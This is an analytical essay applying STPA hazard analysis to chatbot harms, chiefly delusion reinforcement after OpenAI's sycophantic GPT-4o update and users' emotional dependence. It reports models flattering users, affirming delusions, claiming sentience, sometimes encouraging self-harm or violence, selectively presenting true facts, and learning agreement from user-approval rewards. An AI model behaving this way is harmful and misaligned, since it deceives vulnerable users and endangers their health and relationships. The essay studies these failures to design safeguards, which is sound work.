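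The top row of the control structure is for the regulator, which many software engineers would leave out. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to products that use machine learning, includes government regulation, staff training and human oversight among the controllers an analyst should consider. In early 2025, some products had almost nothing in the regulator's row. According to *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), most companion chatbots reached the public without regulatory oversight, clinical validation or advice from mental health professionals until recent rules began to change this.

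The interface is a less obvious candidate for its own row, but the app seems to do more than pass messages between the user and the model. The best evidence for this comes from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026). The study ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas. Half of the conversations used the ChatGPT app, and half used the API, which gives programmers direct access to a model. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing.

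With GPT-4o, the API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the app, and the app referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the app behaved slightly worse. So a developer who tests only through the API may be testing something considerably different from what users get. The comparison assumes that OpenAI served the same underlying model both ways, which Kirgis and colleagues could not check. They also used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so they did not test the effect of memory.

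Memory probably matters too. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which identical prompts got different responses in real users' sessions than in fresh calls to the model, because the products personalise their replies. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect.

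### The user's second role

Most people would draw the user above the model, as the person who gives the orders, and Leveson and Thomas would agree. By their criteria, a controller makes purposeful decisions to reach a goal, and usually supervises and has authority over what it controls. Provoking a response is not enough. A pilot who declares an emergency forces air traffic control to react but is not in charge of the airspace.

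By the same criteria, it is doubtful whether the model controls the user. It has no authority over the user, and nothing in the diagram requires it to have goals of its own. The company has goals for its users, such as getting them to return, and it shapes the replies through training and product design. The most defensible drawing therefore puts the goal with the developer and operator, and treats the model and the app as their means of acting on the user. An aircraft's automatic brakes similarly choose the pressure from moment to moment to meet goals that someone else has set. In this drawing, the user appears twice, above the model as someone giving instructions and below it as someone whose beliefs and habits the service changes.

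Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom rarely affect the results, because a control action wrongly labelled as feedback will come up again when the analyst looks for bad feedback. If they are right, leaving out the lower position would matter little. Their reasoning partly holds for H1. An analyst who drew replies only as feedback to the user would still ask what happens if the feedback is wrong, and might write "the reply confirms a false belief and the user acts on it". But the analyst would not go through the four types of unsafe control action, so would have less reason to ask what happens if the service fails to question a belief or carries on for too many hours.

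The omission matters most for H2. Every reply to a dependent user may be accurate and kind, so there is no bad feedback to find. The hazard is the role the replies have come to play in the user's life. If the diagram shows the user only as a controller, nobody in it is responsible for monitoring the user's condition, and dependence looks like a free choice by the person in charge. H3 hardly changes, because the user matters there mainly as the agent's supervisor.

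Researchers and clinicians had reached a similar picture through other approaches. Studies by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that both the model's and the user's behaviour can influence the user's social and emotional wellbeing. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), whose writers include clinicians in UK mental health services, recommends studying the chatbot and user as two interacting systems.

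In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) estimated how chatbots and users influence each other. They collected 390,447 chat messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. They then estimated how earlier messages changed the odds that the next one would endorse a delusion. They compared a statistical model that allowed influence in both directions with one that left out any influence of the chatbot on the user, as if the chatbot merely echoed what it received. The two-way model fitted much better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom.

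Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but became the stronger of the two after about two turns. The largest accumulated effect was the chatbot's effect on itself. On average, its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds of it sending another delusional message, while its effect on users raised the odds by a little under half.

This suggests adding another arrow to the diagram, from the model back to itself. Each reply becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next one, so the model's feedback includes its own earlier output and any errors in it. Engineers working on chatbots in 2025 knew this, and an analyst could have drawn the arrow without knowing of any incidents.

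The study has serious limits as evidence of cause. Most of the 19 participants came from a support group whose members felt that chatbots had harmed them. An experiment would have been unethical, so Mehta and colleagues could show only that delusional replies help predict delusional messages from the user. A worsening episode of illness could cause both. The labels were also rough, as human raters disagreed with the language model on about a third of the user messages it had marked as delusional. The results support drawing the user lower in the control structure for this group, but they provide no estimate of how many other users this applies to.

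### Three loops

The *conversation loop* takes seconds or minutes. The user writes, the model replies, and the next message reflects how the reply affected the user's mood and beliefs. In a coding agent, the model also runs commands that change data, and it receives the output as text.

In the *product loop*, the operator changes a feature or releases a new version, checks usage figures, and decides what to keep. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but the company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success.

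The *training loop* is slower. OpenAI has the model write answers to a prompt, rates them using reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The company then runs evaluations, lets experts try the new version, and gives it to a small number of users. It compares these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns with those of other users. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in this way in about a year, including the sycophantic update of April 2025.

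### Ashby's four conditions

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) lists four conditions for controlling any process. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have a model of it, and be able to observe its state. Falzone and Treynor Sloss recommend these conditions as a checklist and trace them to W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things). Leveson gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Its captain could have stayed in port, but his model of the ship was wrong, and he left believing that the car deck doors were shut.

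A controller can meet all four conditions for one goal and fail them for another. The product loop, for example, is well equipped to raise return rates. The table shows whether each loop could prevent H1 and H2. It splits the conversation loop in two because the user and the service each act on the other.

| Loop | Goal | Action | Process model | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation: service acting on user | Only in general rules | Present | Weak | Mostly missing |
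| Conversation: user directing service | Present, but can change with the user's state | Present | Often wrong | Partial |
| Product | Missing | Present | Treats return as benefit | Missing |
| Training | Partial | Present, but slow | Treats liking as benefit | Missing for long conversations |

Every controller has some way to act. The chatbot can question a user's belief, the operator can end a session or remove a feature, and the developer can retrain the model. The gaps are mostly in what the controllers can observe, as they were in Google's quota tool.

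In the conversation loop, the service receives only text, so the model gets no sign that the user has stopped sleeping or quarrelled with their family unless the user mentions it. The text can also be misleading. Mehta and colleagues found conversations that seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into sincere belief, so the same words might be harmless one day and alarming a week later. The user supervises the service and can stop at any time, but many of the delusions in that study were about the chatbot itself, such as the belief that it was sentient. In those cases, the user had a false picture of the service they were supervising.

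An operator cannot detect H2 from return rates, because satisfied users and dependent users both come back every day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which signs of emotional dependence went together with heavy use. If dependence raises return rates, an operator who measures success by them and keeps whatever raises them will tend to keep features that cause dependence.

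OpenAI could have observed more. The same report quotes the company's estimate that about 0.15% of users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users that its chief executive reported in October 2025. The company could therefore estimate the state of its users from their messages, at least in aggregate. The estimate is rough, and it does not identify which conversation needs a different reply.

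The training loop relies on ratings from users, including those whose judgement is failing, a flaw engineers would recognise from physical sensors. A user who believes they have made a world-changing discovery will probably approve of a reply that agrees. Each rating also covers only one reply, whereas a delusion may build up over hundreds. OpenAI acknowledges that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and its release checks did not yet test for that.

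The warnings that did arrive came by a route nobody had designed. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, one of the first signs was a run of puzzling emails to the company's leaders in March 2025. The senders said they had had incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had. Because they were describing something they valued, a reader had no obvious reason to treat the emails as reports of harm.

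A regulator has an even poorer view of the service. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed, so an outside audit can go out of date even if the product's name stays the same.

The gaps for H3 are narrower and easier to describe. The user or the company has a clear goal of keeping the data and can refuse permission for a command. However, they may lack an accurate model of which database the agent is connected to, or may not see the command before it runs.

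Leveson also points out that control actions take time to have an effect, and that slow feedback limits what a controller can correct. Five major updates in a year is roughly one every ten weeks, and a conversation can go from fiction to sincere delusion much faster. The developer can retrain the model to make the next version safer for everyone, but not in time to help a user who is in trouble tonight. Only something that acts within the conversation loop can help that user, and to do so well it would need information about the user that the service in this diagram mostly lacks.

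## Delusion reinforcement analysed with STPA

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

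OpenAI published two explanations of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier and shorter one, blames too much weight on short-term feedback and too little thought about how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, from 2 May, is more useful to a hazard analyst because it describes the mechanism. The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

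The release process then failed to catch the sycophancy. The new version generally did well in offline tests on prepared prompts, and users in the small trial liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

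Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy. In STAMP's terms, OpenAI had the right safety constraint, but nothing enforced it.

### What people did in long conversations

The sycophantic version was in use for about five days, too short to account for most of the delusions people have since reported. Some of the trouble came earlier, including the puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March. Two studies from 2026 describe the longer-running problem.

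Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chats of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. These appear to be the same 19 people whose messages Mehta and colleagues modelled. The logs hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviour and had a language model apply them to every message. The model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time, so percentages based on its coding are approximate.

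The chatbot was sycophantic in more than 70% of its messages. In 37.5% it attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. About 15.5% of the users' own messages showed delusional thinking. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message, though this could be only because people who talk for hours are more likely to fall in love.

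Some of the replies were dangerous in themselves. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. After the 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence only 17% of the time. The paper gives two different figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged the violence.

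*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers more people in less detail, analysing 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the people affected and the rest from relatives, partners or friends. Clinically experienced raters found signs of delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Over half of the 185 reports mentioned social isolation, a sixth mentioned job loss, and four described a death by suicide.

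These figures cannot be read as rates, because people who contact a support group about harm from chatbots are bound to describe such harm. The researchers could not verify the accounts or establish a diagnosis, and their raters agreed only moderately about whether a delusion was present. Short reports may also omit what the chatbot said, so "validated in 50 of 102" could be well below the true number. Morrin and colleagues call the work "preliminary signal detection" and make no claim about cause.

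In the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues mention the sycophantic update and ChatGPT's new memory across chats, which arrived in the same month, but allow that the cluster may simply reflect growing use. The update lasted only five days, so it is very unlikely to explain a six-month cluster. The survey's timing may also have contributed, because it opened in August 2025, when people harmed that spring and summer were probably the most likely to respond.

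### Six unsafe control actions

Hazard H1 is that the service sustains or strengthens a dangerous false belief. The table lists six ways in which the control actions of the model, the interface and the operator could lead to this hazard. Another analyst would word them differently and probably find more.

| | Controller | Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | Model | Given | The model affirms or elaborates a belief when the user is losing contact with reality |
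| U2 | Model | Not given | The model does not urge the user to check with someone outside the chat when the user is about to act on a dangerous false belief |
| U3 | Model | Stopped too soon | The model stops disputing a dangerous false belief when the user repeats it without new evidence |
| U4 | Interface | Given | The interface adds a memory that records a delusion as fact when the user opens a new conversation |
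| U5 | Interface | Applied too long | The interface keeps a session going when the exchange has been strengthening a dangerous false belief for hours |
| U6 | Operator | Given | The operator releases an update when the new version affirms false beliefs more readily than the old one |

The lack of a sycophancy test belongs in the loss scenario, not in U6. Defining U6 as "the operator releases an update when no test measures sycophancy" would be closer to what OpenAI did, but releasing an untested update does no harm if the update is sound. The missing test explains why the operator would release a bad update without knowing it. Keeping the test out of U6 also means that U6 covers an operator that has a sycophancy test but releases a bad update because the test is poor.

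The first three entries come from asking the four standard questions about one action, the reply. A team would reach them quickly once it accepted "the user is losing contact with reality" as a context. Hindsight could bias the decision to accept that context, although warnings about chatbots and psychosis were on record before April 2025.

### How the model and the interface come to act unsafely

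In the most likely scenario for U1, the model's picture of the user is wrong. The messages read like fiction, so the model keeps playing along after the user has stopped pretending. In *DelusionEval*, a test built from the same chat logs, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) observed this in a Qwen model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model frequently justified harmful replies as creative writing, metaphor or roleplay. In one exchange, it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was "alive" through the user's love.

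A constraint against U1 that depends on recognising a deluded user would fail in this scenario, and it is doubtful how well a model can detect a user's mental state at all. It is safer to require that the model never present an unverified claim as true, whoever the user is. OpenAI adopted a similar rule later in 2025, when it rewrote the Model Spec to tell its models to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that might relate to mental distress. The constraint should only require the model to withhold endorsement, because a model that had to contradict every unlikely claim would tell some people who really are being stalked that they are imagining it. The train doors posed the same kind of problem, since preventing one hazard allowed another.

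In the scenario for U2, a safeguard depends on a signal that the user never gives. Many products respond to an explicit mention of suicide or to a diagnosis the user has disclosed. Of the 185 reports, only 11 mentioned an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of patients with "AI psychosis" at one large medical centre were in their first episode. Someone in a first episode has no diagnosis to disclose, so the constraint should apply when the user proposes an action such as stopping medication, resigning or confronting someone. The model should then urge them to talk to another person first.

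U3 has the best direct evidence of any scenario, though it is from small tests that came too late to inform the analysis. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had simulated users put delusional claims to three models, mainly Claude Haiku 5.5. The models pushed back when he told them to be honest or had them assess their own conduct midway through, but they affirmed the claims again within a few turns of the user returning to the delusion. They criticised the same claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation. Luthra suggests, but did not test, that a model's earlier agreement outweighs a short correction. This fits the finding by Mehta and colleagues that a chatbot's strongest influence was on itself.

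If he is right, telling the model to hold its ground is a weak constraint, because the instruction competes with thousands of words of agreement. For a stronger constraint, the service could pass the user's central claim to a second copy of the model that has not seen the chat, and stop the first copy from endorsing the claim if the second rejects it. This is a suggestion that nobody in these studies has tried.

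The interface can undo such safeguards between conversations. Under U4, the app saves "the user has discovered faster-than-light travel" as a fact about the user, and the next conversation starts from that premise. The constraint is to store such statements as the user's claims, not as facts. It would not have helped with one of the 19 users, who got the chatbot to write a ritual message that preserved its personality and then pasted it into new conversations, because the constraint covers only what the app itself stores.

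The app could measure how long a session had lasted, so the flaw behind U5 in the spring of 2025 would have been that nothing used this figure to prevent it. A limit on conversation length, the obvious constraint, fits the evidence badly. The median conversation in the chat logs had only 14 messages, but the 19 users averaged about 250 conversations each, and some exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. A limit would have to count across conversations and take account of whether the subject was the same, which would make it much more intrusive.

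### How the operator comes to release a bad update

U6 needs a two-part scenario that explains how the new version became sycophantic and why nobody stopped it. The developer rewards replies that users like. Some users like agreement, so the model learns to agree. The operator then tries the new version on a sample of users and asks, in effect, whether they like it. This test cannot correct the problem because it relies on the same flawed measurement that was used to train the model.

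This is a common-cause fault, like a blocked tube that feeds two altimeters. STPA analysts routinely look for such flaws by following each feedback path and asking what happens if the reading is wrong.

Inverting U6 gives the constraint "the operator must not release a version that affirms false beliefs more readily", which has the same weakness as Google's quota rule. OpenAI could have followed it in good faith in April and still released the update, because its measurements showed nothing wrong. A usable constraint has to require independent evidence. The operator must measure agreement with false beliefs by some means other than user approval, and if an expert tester is uneasy about a version, the operator must hold the release until someone has explained why. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would do both, by adding sycophancy to its release tests and blocking launches because of qualitative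 signals even when trial results looked good.

That autumn, OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases. Its addendum to the GPT-5 system card introduces test cases for users who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania.

### A rational user who still spirals

The six unsafe control actions all assume a defect in the loop, such as a credulous user or a false reply, but a delusional spiral can occur without one. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this by simulating a user who weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires and a chatbot that only tends to agree.

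In one of their illustrations, a user starts at even odds on whether vaccines are safe, which they are. The conversation has 100 rounds of four steps each.

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two news items. Because vaccines are safe, each item is favourable with probability 3/5 and unfavourable with probability 2/5. If they were dangerous, the two probabilities would be the other way round.
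3. The chatbot reports one item. With probability 1 − π it is impartial, and truthfully reports one of the two at random. With probability π it is sycophantic, and reports whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make the item up.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The chatbot has no aim of convincing her of anything. It only validates what she said last.

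Each unfavourable report multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, and each favourable one divides them by 1.5. One unfavourable report therefore takes her from 50% to 60%, and five take her to 88%. Once she has heard twelve more unfavourable reports than favourable ones, she is over 99% sure, which is Chandra and colleagues' threshold for a "catastrophic" spiral.

With an impartial chatbot this almost never happens. The true evidence favours vaccines by three to two, so the chance that unfavourable reports ever outnumber favourable ones by twelve is (2/3)¹², a little under 1%. With a sycophantic chatbot, the chance that the next report is unfavourable is π*b* + (2/5)(1 − π), where *b* is her current belief that vaccines are dangerous. This is more than half whenever *b* is greater than 0.4 + 0.1/π.

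There is a tipping point that depends on how sycophantic the chatbot is. For a chatbot that panders half the time, it is 60% confidence in the false belief. An undecided user who hears two unfavourable items in a row is already past it, at 69%, and from there each reply is more likely to strengthen the belief than to weaken it. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put the sycophancy of leading models at 50% to 70%.

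They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π. The rate of catastrophic spirals rose from almost nothing to one half at π = 1. At that value the chatbot always panders, and the user ends up certain of one answer or the other depending on chance at the start. Even at π = 0.1 the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. For comparison, they also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every level, so the additional spirals come from the link between the user's opinion and the chatbot's answer.

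They then tried two remedies. The first was to make the chatbot truthful, so that it could choose which item to report but not invent one. This lowered the rate of spirals but did not remove the effect, because a selection of true items can still mislead the user. A truthful sycophant can support a user who says that vaccines are dangerous whenever at least one of the two items is unfavourable, which happens 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would give her an unfavourable item only 40% of the time.

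The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She now knows how a sycophantic chatbot would behave and estimates π from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but they remained significantly above the impartial baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They declined from 0.6 upwards because a chatbot that always agrees is easy to detect. A moderately sycophantic one is informative often enough that she keeps taking its replies into account.

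Combining the remedies did not produce the sum of their separate benefits. When users had been warned, the truthful sycophantic chatbot caused more delusional spirals than the one that made things up, presumably because selective truth is harder to detect. The rate of spirals still exceeded the baseline at π = 0.2 and above.

Two real cases fit the result about warnings. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe in early 2025 that he was trapped in a false universe, took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men kept using their chatbots after they began to suspect that the chatbots were flattering them.

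### What the simulation adds to the control diagram

U1 describes a bad reply, but a reviewer who checked each message in the truthful version of the simulation against the facts would pass them all. The interaction is unsafe because the model's choice of evidence depends on the opinion the user has just expressed. Since this is a property of the loop, the diagram needs a link from the user's stated view to the model's selection of facts, and the analysis needs a seventh constraint: the facts the model selects must not depend on which side the user has taken.

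Engineers can test this constraint without knowing anything about the user's mind. They ask the same question twice, once as someone who fears vaccines and once as someone who trusts them, and compare the evidence in the two answers. The answers may differ in tone but should present the same balance of facts.

The simulation also weakens the case for a label warning that chatbots tend to agree with people, which many analysts would propose when the user's process model of the chatbot is wrong. The label helps a perfect reasoner a good deal, but not enough. I would not expect it to work better for someone who has stopped sleeping.

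Chandra and colleagues describe their perfect reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but her only evidence comes from the chatbot, whereas real users have friends who object. She also starts at even odds. Someone who begins almost certain that vaccines are safe will usually say so, and the sycophantic chatbot will confirm it. The simulation therefore accounts better for an undecided user who comes to hold a false belief than for one who moves step by step from a sensible belief to an outlandish one. Unlike a real chatbot, the simulated one does not read its own earlier replies.

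### What DelusionEval measures

Moore, Mock and colleagues took 589 conversation excerpts, of up to 20 messages each, from 18 users in the chat-log study. They showed a model the real transcript up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. For the following turn they went back to the original transcript, so the model's own reply never entered the conversation. A second language model scored every reply for 16 behaviours. The table shows the percentage of replies that had each of three of these behaviours.

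| Model | Endorses a delusion | Presents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chats | 85 | 81 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 45 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 14 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 27 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 50 | 37 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62 | 66 | 37 |

The top row is high because the researchers deliberately picked stretches in which the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o scores far better on replay than in the original chats, most of which were with GPT-4o. The remaining rows are better compared with each other, although the companies' release dates differ.

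OpenAI's models have not improved steadily. On the four delusion-related behaviours combined, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32%, GPT-4o about 50% and GPT-5.4 about 16%. The tested GPT-4o version dates from November 2024, five months before the sycophantic update. The weakness was therefore already present, so going back to an earlier GPT-4o is unlikely to have fixed it.

Conversation length still matters. When Moore, Mock and colleagues added 350 earlier messages before a conversation, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested five models at three conversation lengths and found more mixed results. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse as the delusional history grew, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. The study used a single simulated conversation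 that escalates, and its invented delusion may be easier to recognise than the real ones in DelusionEval. Even so, a long history can alert a model to a delusion as well as worsen its responses.

DelusionEval tests U1 and U2 much better than it tests the loop. Each model takes over a conversation that has already gone wrong with another model, so it never has to respond to the effects of its own earlier answers. A model could score well and still drift by itself over a month, or score badly but never have got into such a conversation. The test also leaves out memory, draws on only 18 users, and had some funding from OpenAI and Google. Given these limits, it is good for comparing versions but a poor basis for declaring a model safe, as DelusionEval itself warns.

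No DelusionEval scores seem to be public for the models released since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk comes from context rather than an explicit request. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing. Both categories are broad, so Luthra's tests in November 2026, in which Haiku 5.5 went back to affirming delusions, are a more direct check on a recent model, though a small one.

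### Scoring the match

The April update and the long spirals need separate scores, because they are failures of different loops.

| Level | Training loop: the April update | Conversation loop: the long spirals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Unsafe control action in context | Yes (U6) | Yes (U1 to U3), if the team lists the user's grip on reality as a context |
| 3. Causal scenario | Yes: user approval both trains the model and clears it for release | Mostly: the model mistakes sincerity for fiction, and its past agreement outweighs a correction |
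| 4. Requirement that would have blocked it | Probably | No |

The middle column gives level 4 because the problem was so visible. Expert testers had sensed it before the release, and OpenAI could see it within two days of the full release. Even a mediocre independent test would probably have registered a change that large. The match also depends little on hindsight, because it comes from asking the routine question about bad feedback. STPA may not have been necessary here, since anyone who checked which Model Spec rules had a test would have found the same gap. But OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time without closing the gap, so a method that requires people to ask the question still has some value.

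Each requirement proposed here for the conversation loop would reduce the harm, but none would clearly prevent it. OpenAI has had a rule against affirming ungrounded beliefs since late 2025. Its later model GPT-5.4 almost never endorses a delusion outright in DelusionEval, but it presents itself as sentient in one reply in seven and does worse as conversations get longer.

The analysis also missed the danger of selective truth, which a simulation published in 2026 identified. It probably missed this because an unsafe control action is written in a form that directs attention to one reply at a time. Two of its entries are weak. Nobody has shown that saved memories (U4) make delusions worse in general, and the short conversations in the chat logs are evidence against session length (U5) as a main cause.

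## Emotional dependence analysed with STPA

Most of the unsafe control actions in the delusion analysis describe a single bad reply. This approach works poorly for H2, in which the user relies on the service in place of people or care, because a dependent user may never receive a bad reply. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, call this multi-turn harm. It builds up over many exchanges, so an analyst needs evidence about weeks of use. OpenAI had some of this evidence by March 2025.

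### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence. The dependence scale covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

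People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and in less contact with others, after adjustment for their starting scores. The coefficient was largest for dependence, at 0.10, which seems to mean a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for each extra minute a day. Most participants scored near the bottom of that scale, with an average of 1.45 after the first week.

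This result does not show that heavy use causes dependence. Fang and colleagues randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation but let people choose how long to talk, and someone who is becoming attached will talk for longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain why participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people.

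The randomised conditions had small and rather surprising effects. For the same daily usage time, voice users were less dependent than text users, by 0.07 to 0.11 points, although this advantage faded with heavy use. Personal conversations led to slightly less dependence than open-ended ones. Dependence rose fastest with daily usage time among people who had non-personal conversations, such as asking for explanations of historical events. A monitor that looks for emotional language could therefore miss much of the dependence, including that of someone who asks the chatbot to make every decision.

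The trial also casts some doubt on the obvious safeguard of having the chatbot remind people about their friends. The text version did this in about 23% of its messages, more often than either voice version, yet its users were more dependent at a given level of use. This comparison was exploratory, and text users also disclosed more about themselves, so the reminders may have helped, but not enough to prevent the higher dependence.

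### How many users are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened attachment. OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate for users. OpenAI defines unhealthy reliance as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to H2.

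OpenAI warns that these figures may change substantially as its methods improve. The signs are so rare that OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. The clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT had replied well to people in difficulty agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

If the trial's participants resembled ordinary users, the 0.15% figure implies that one or two of the 981 had heightened attachment. A trial would need about 67,000 people to include a hundred such users. This trial therefore measures how a typical user's dependence shifts over a month, but provides very little evidence about the people most likely to end up in H2.

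Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) examined heavy users in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them, and surveyed 4,076 users in November 2024. They compared people who ranked among the top 1,000 users of the voice mode on at least one day with randomly chosen voice users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, and slightly more distressed when the model's voice or personality changed.

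The survey is weak evidence of how common these feelings are, since people chose whether to answer a pop-up. Its date matters here because, by the end of 2024, OpenAI could estimate reliance from conversations and had asked users how a change in the model affected them.

### What flattery does to other relationships

A chatbot could cause H2 without discouraging a friendship. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, describes an experiment with a representative sample of 3,000 people. Those who received uncritical affirmation from a chatbot found that later conversations with people took more effort, and were less satisfied with their social lives. Ifländer and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering chatbots made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to settle conflicts with others.

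Friends disagree, get tired and have problems of their own, so a chatbot that does none of this can make them look worse by comparison. This is a plausible mechanism for H2, and it links dependence to the sycophancy that caused trouble in April 2025. But both experiments measured what people felt or said they were willing to do, not whether they went on to see less of their friends.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

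On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 it announced a second removal, which it carried out on 13 February.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts on X from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Reactions were similar in Japan. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes one user there who reported crying all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again. Lai argues that taking away the choice turned private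 grief into a protest about rights.

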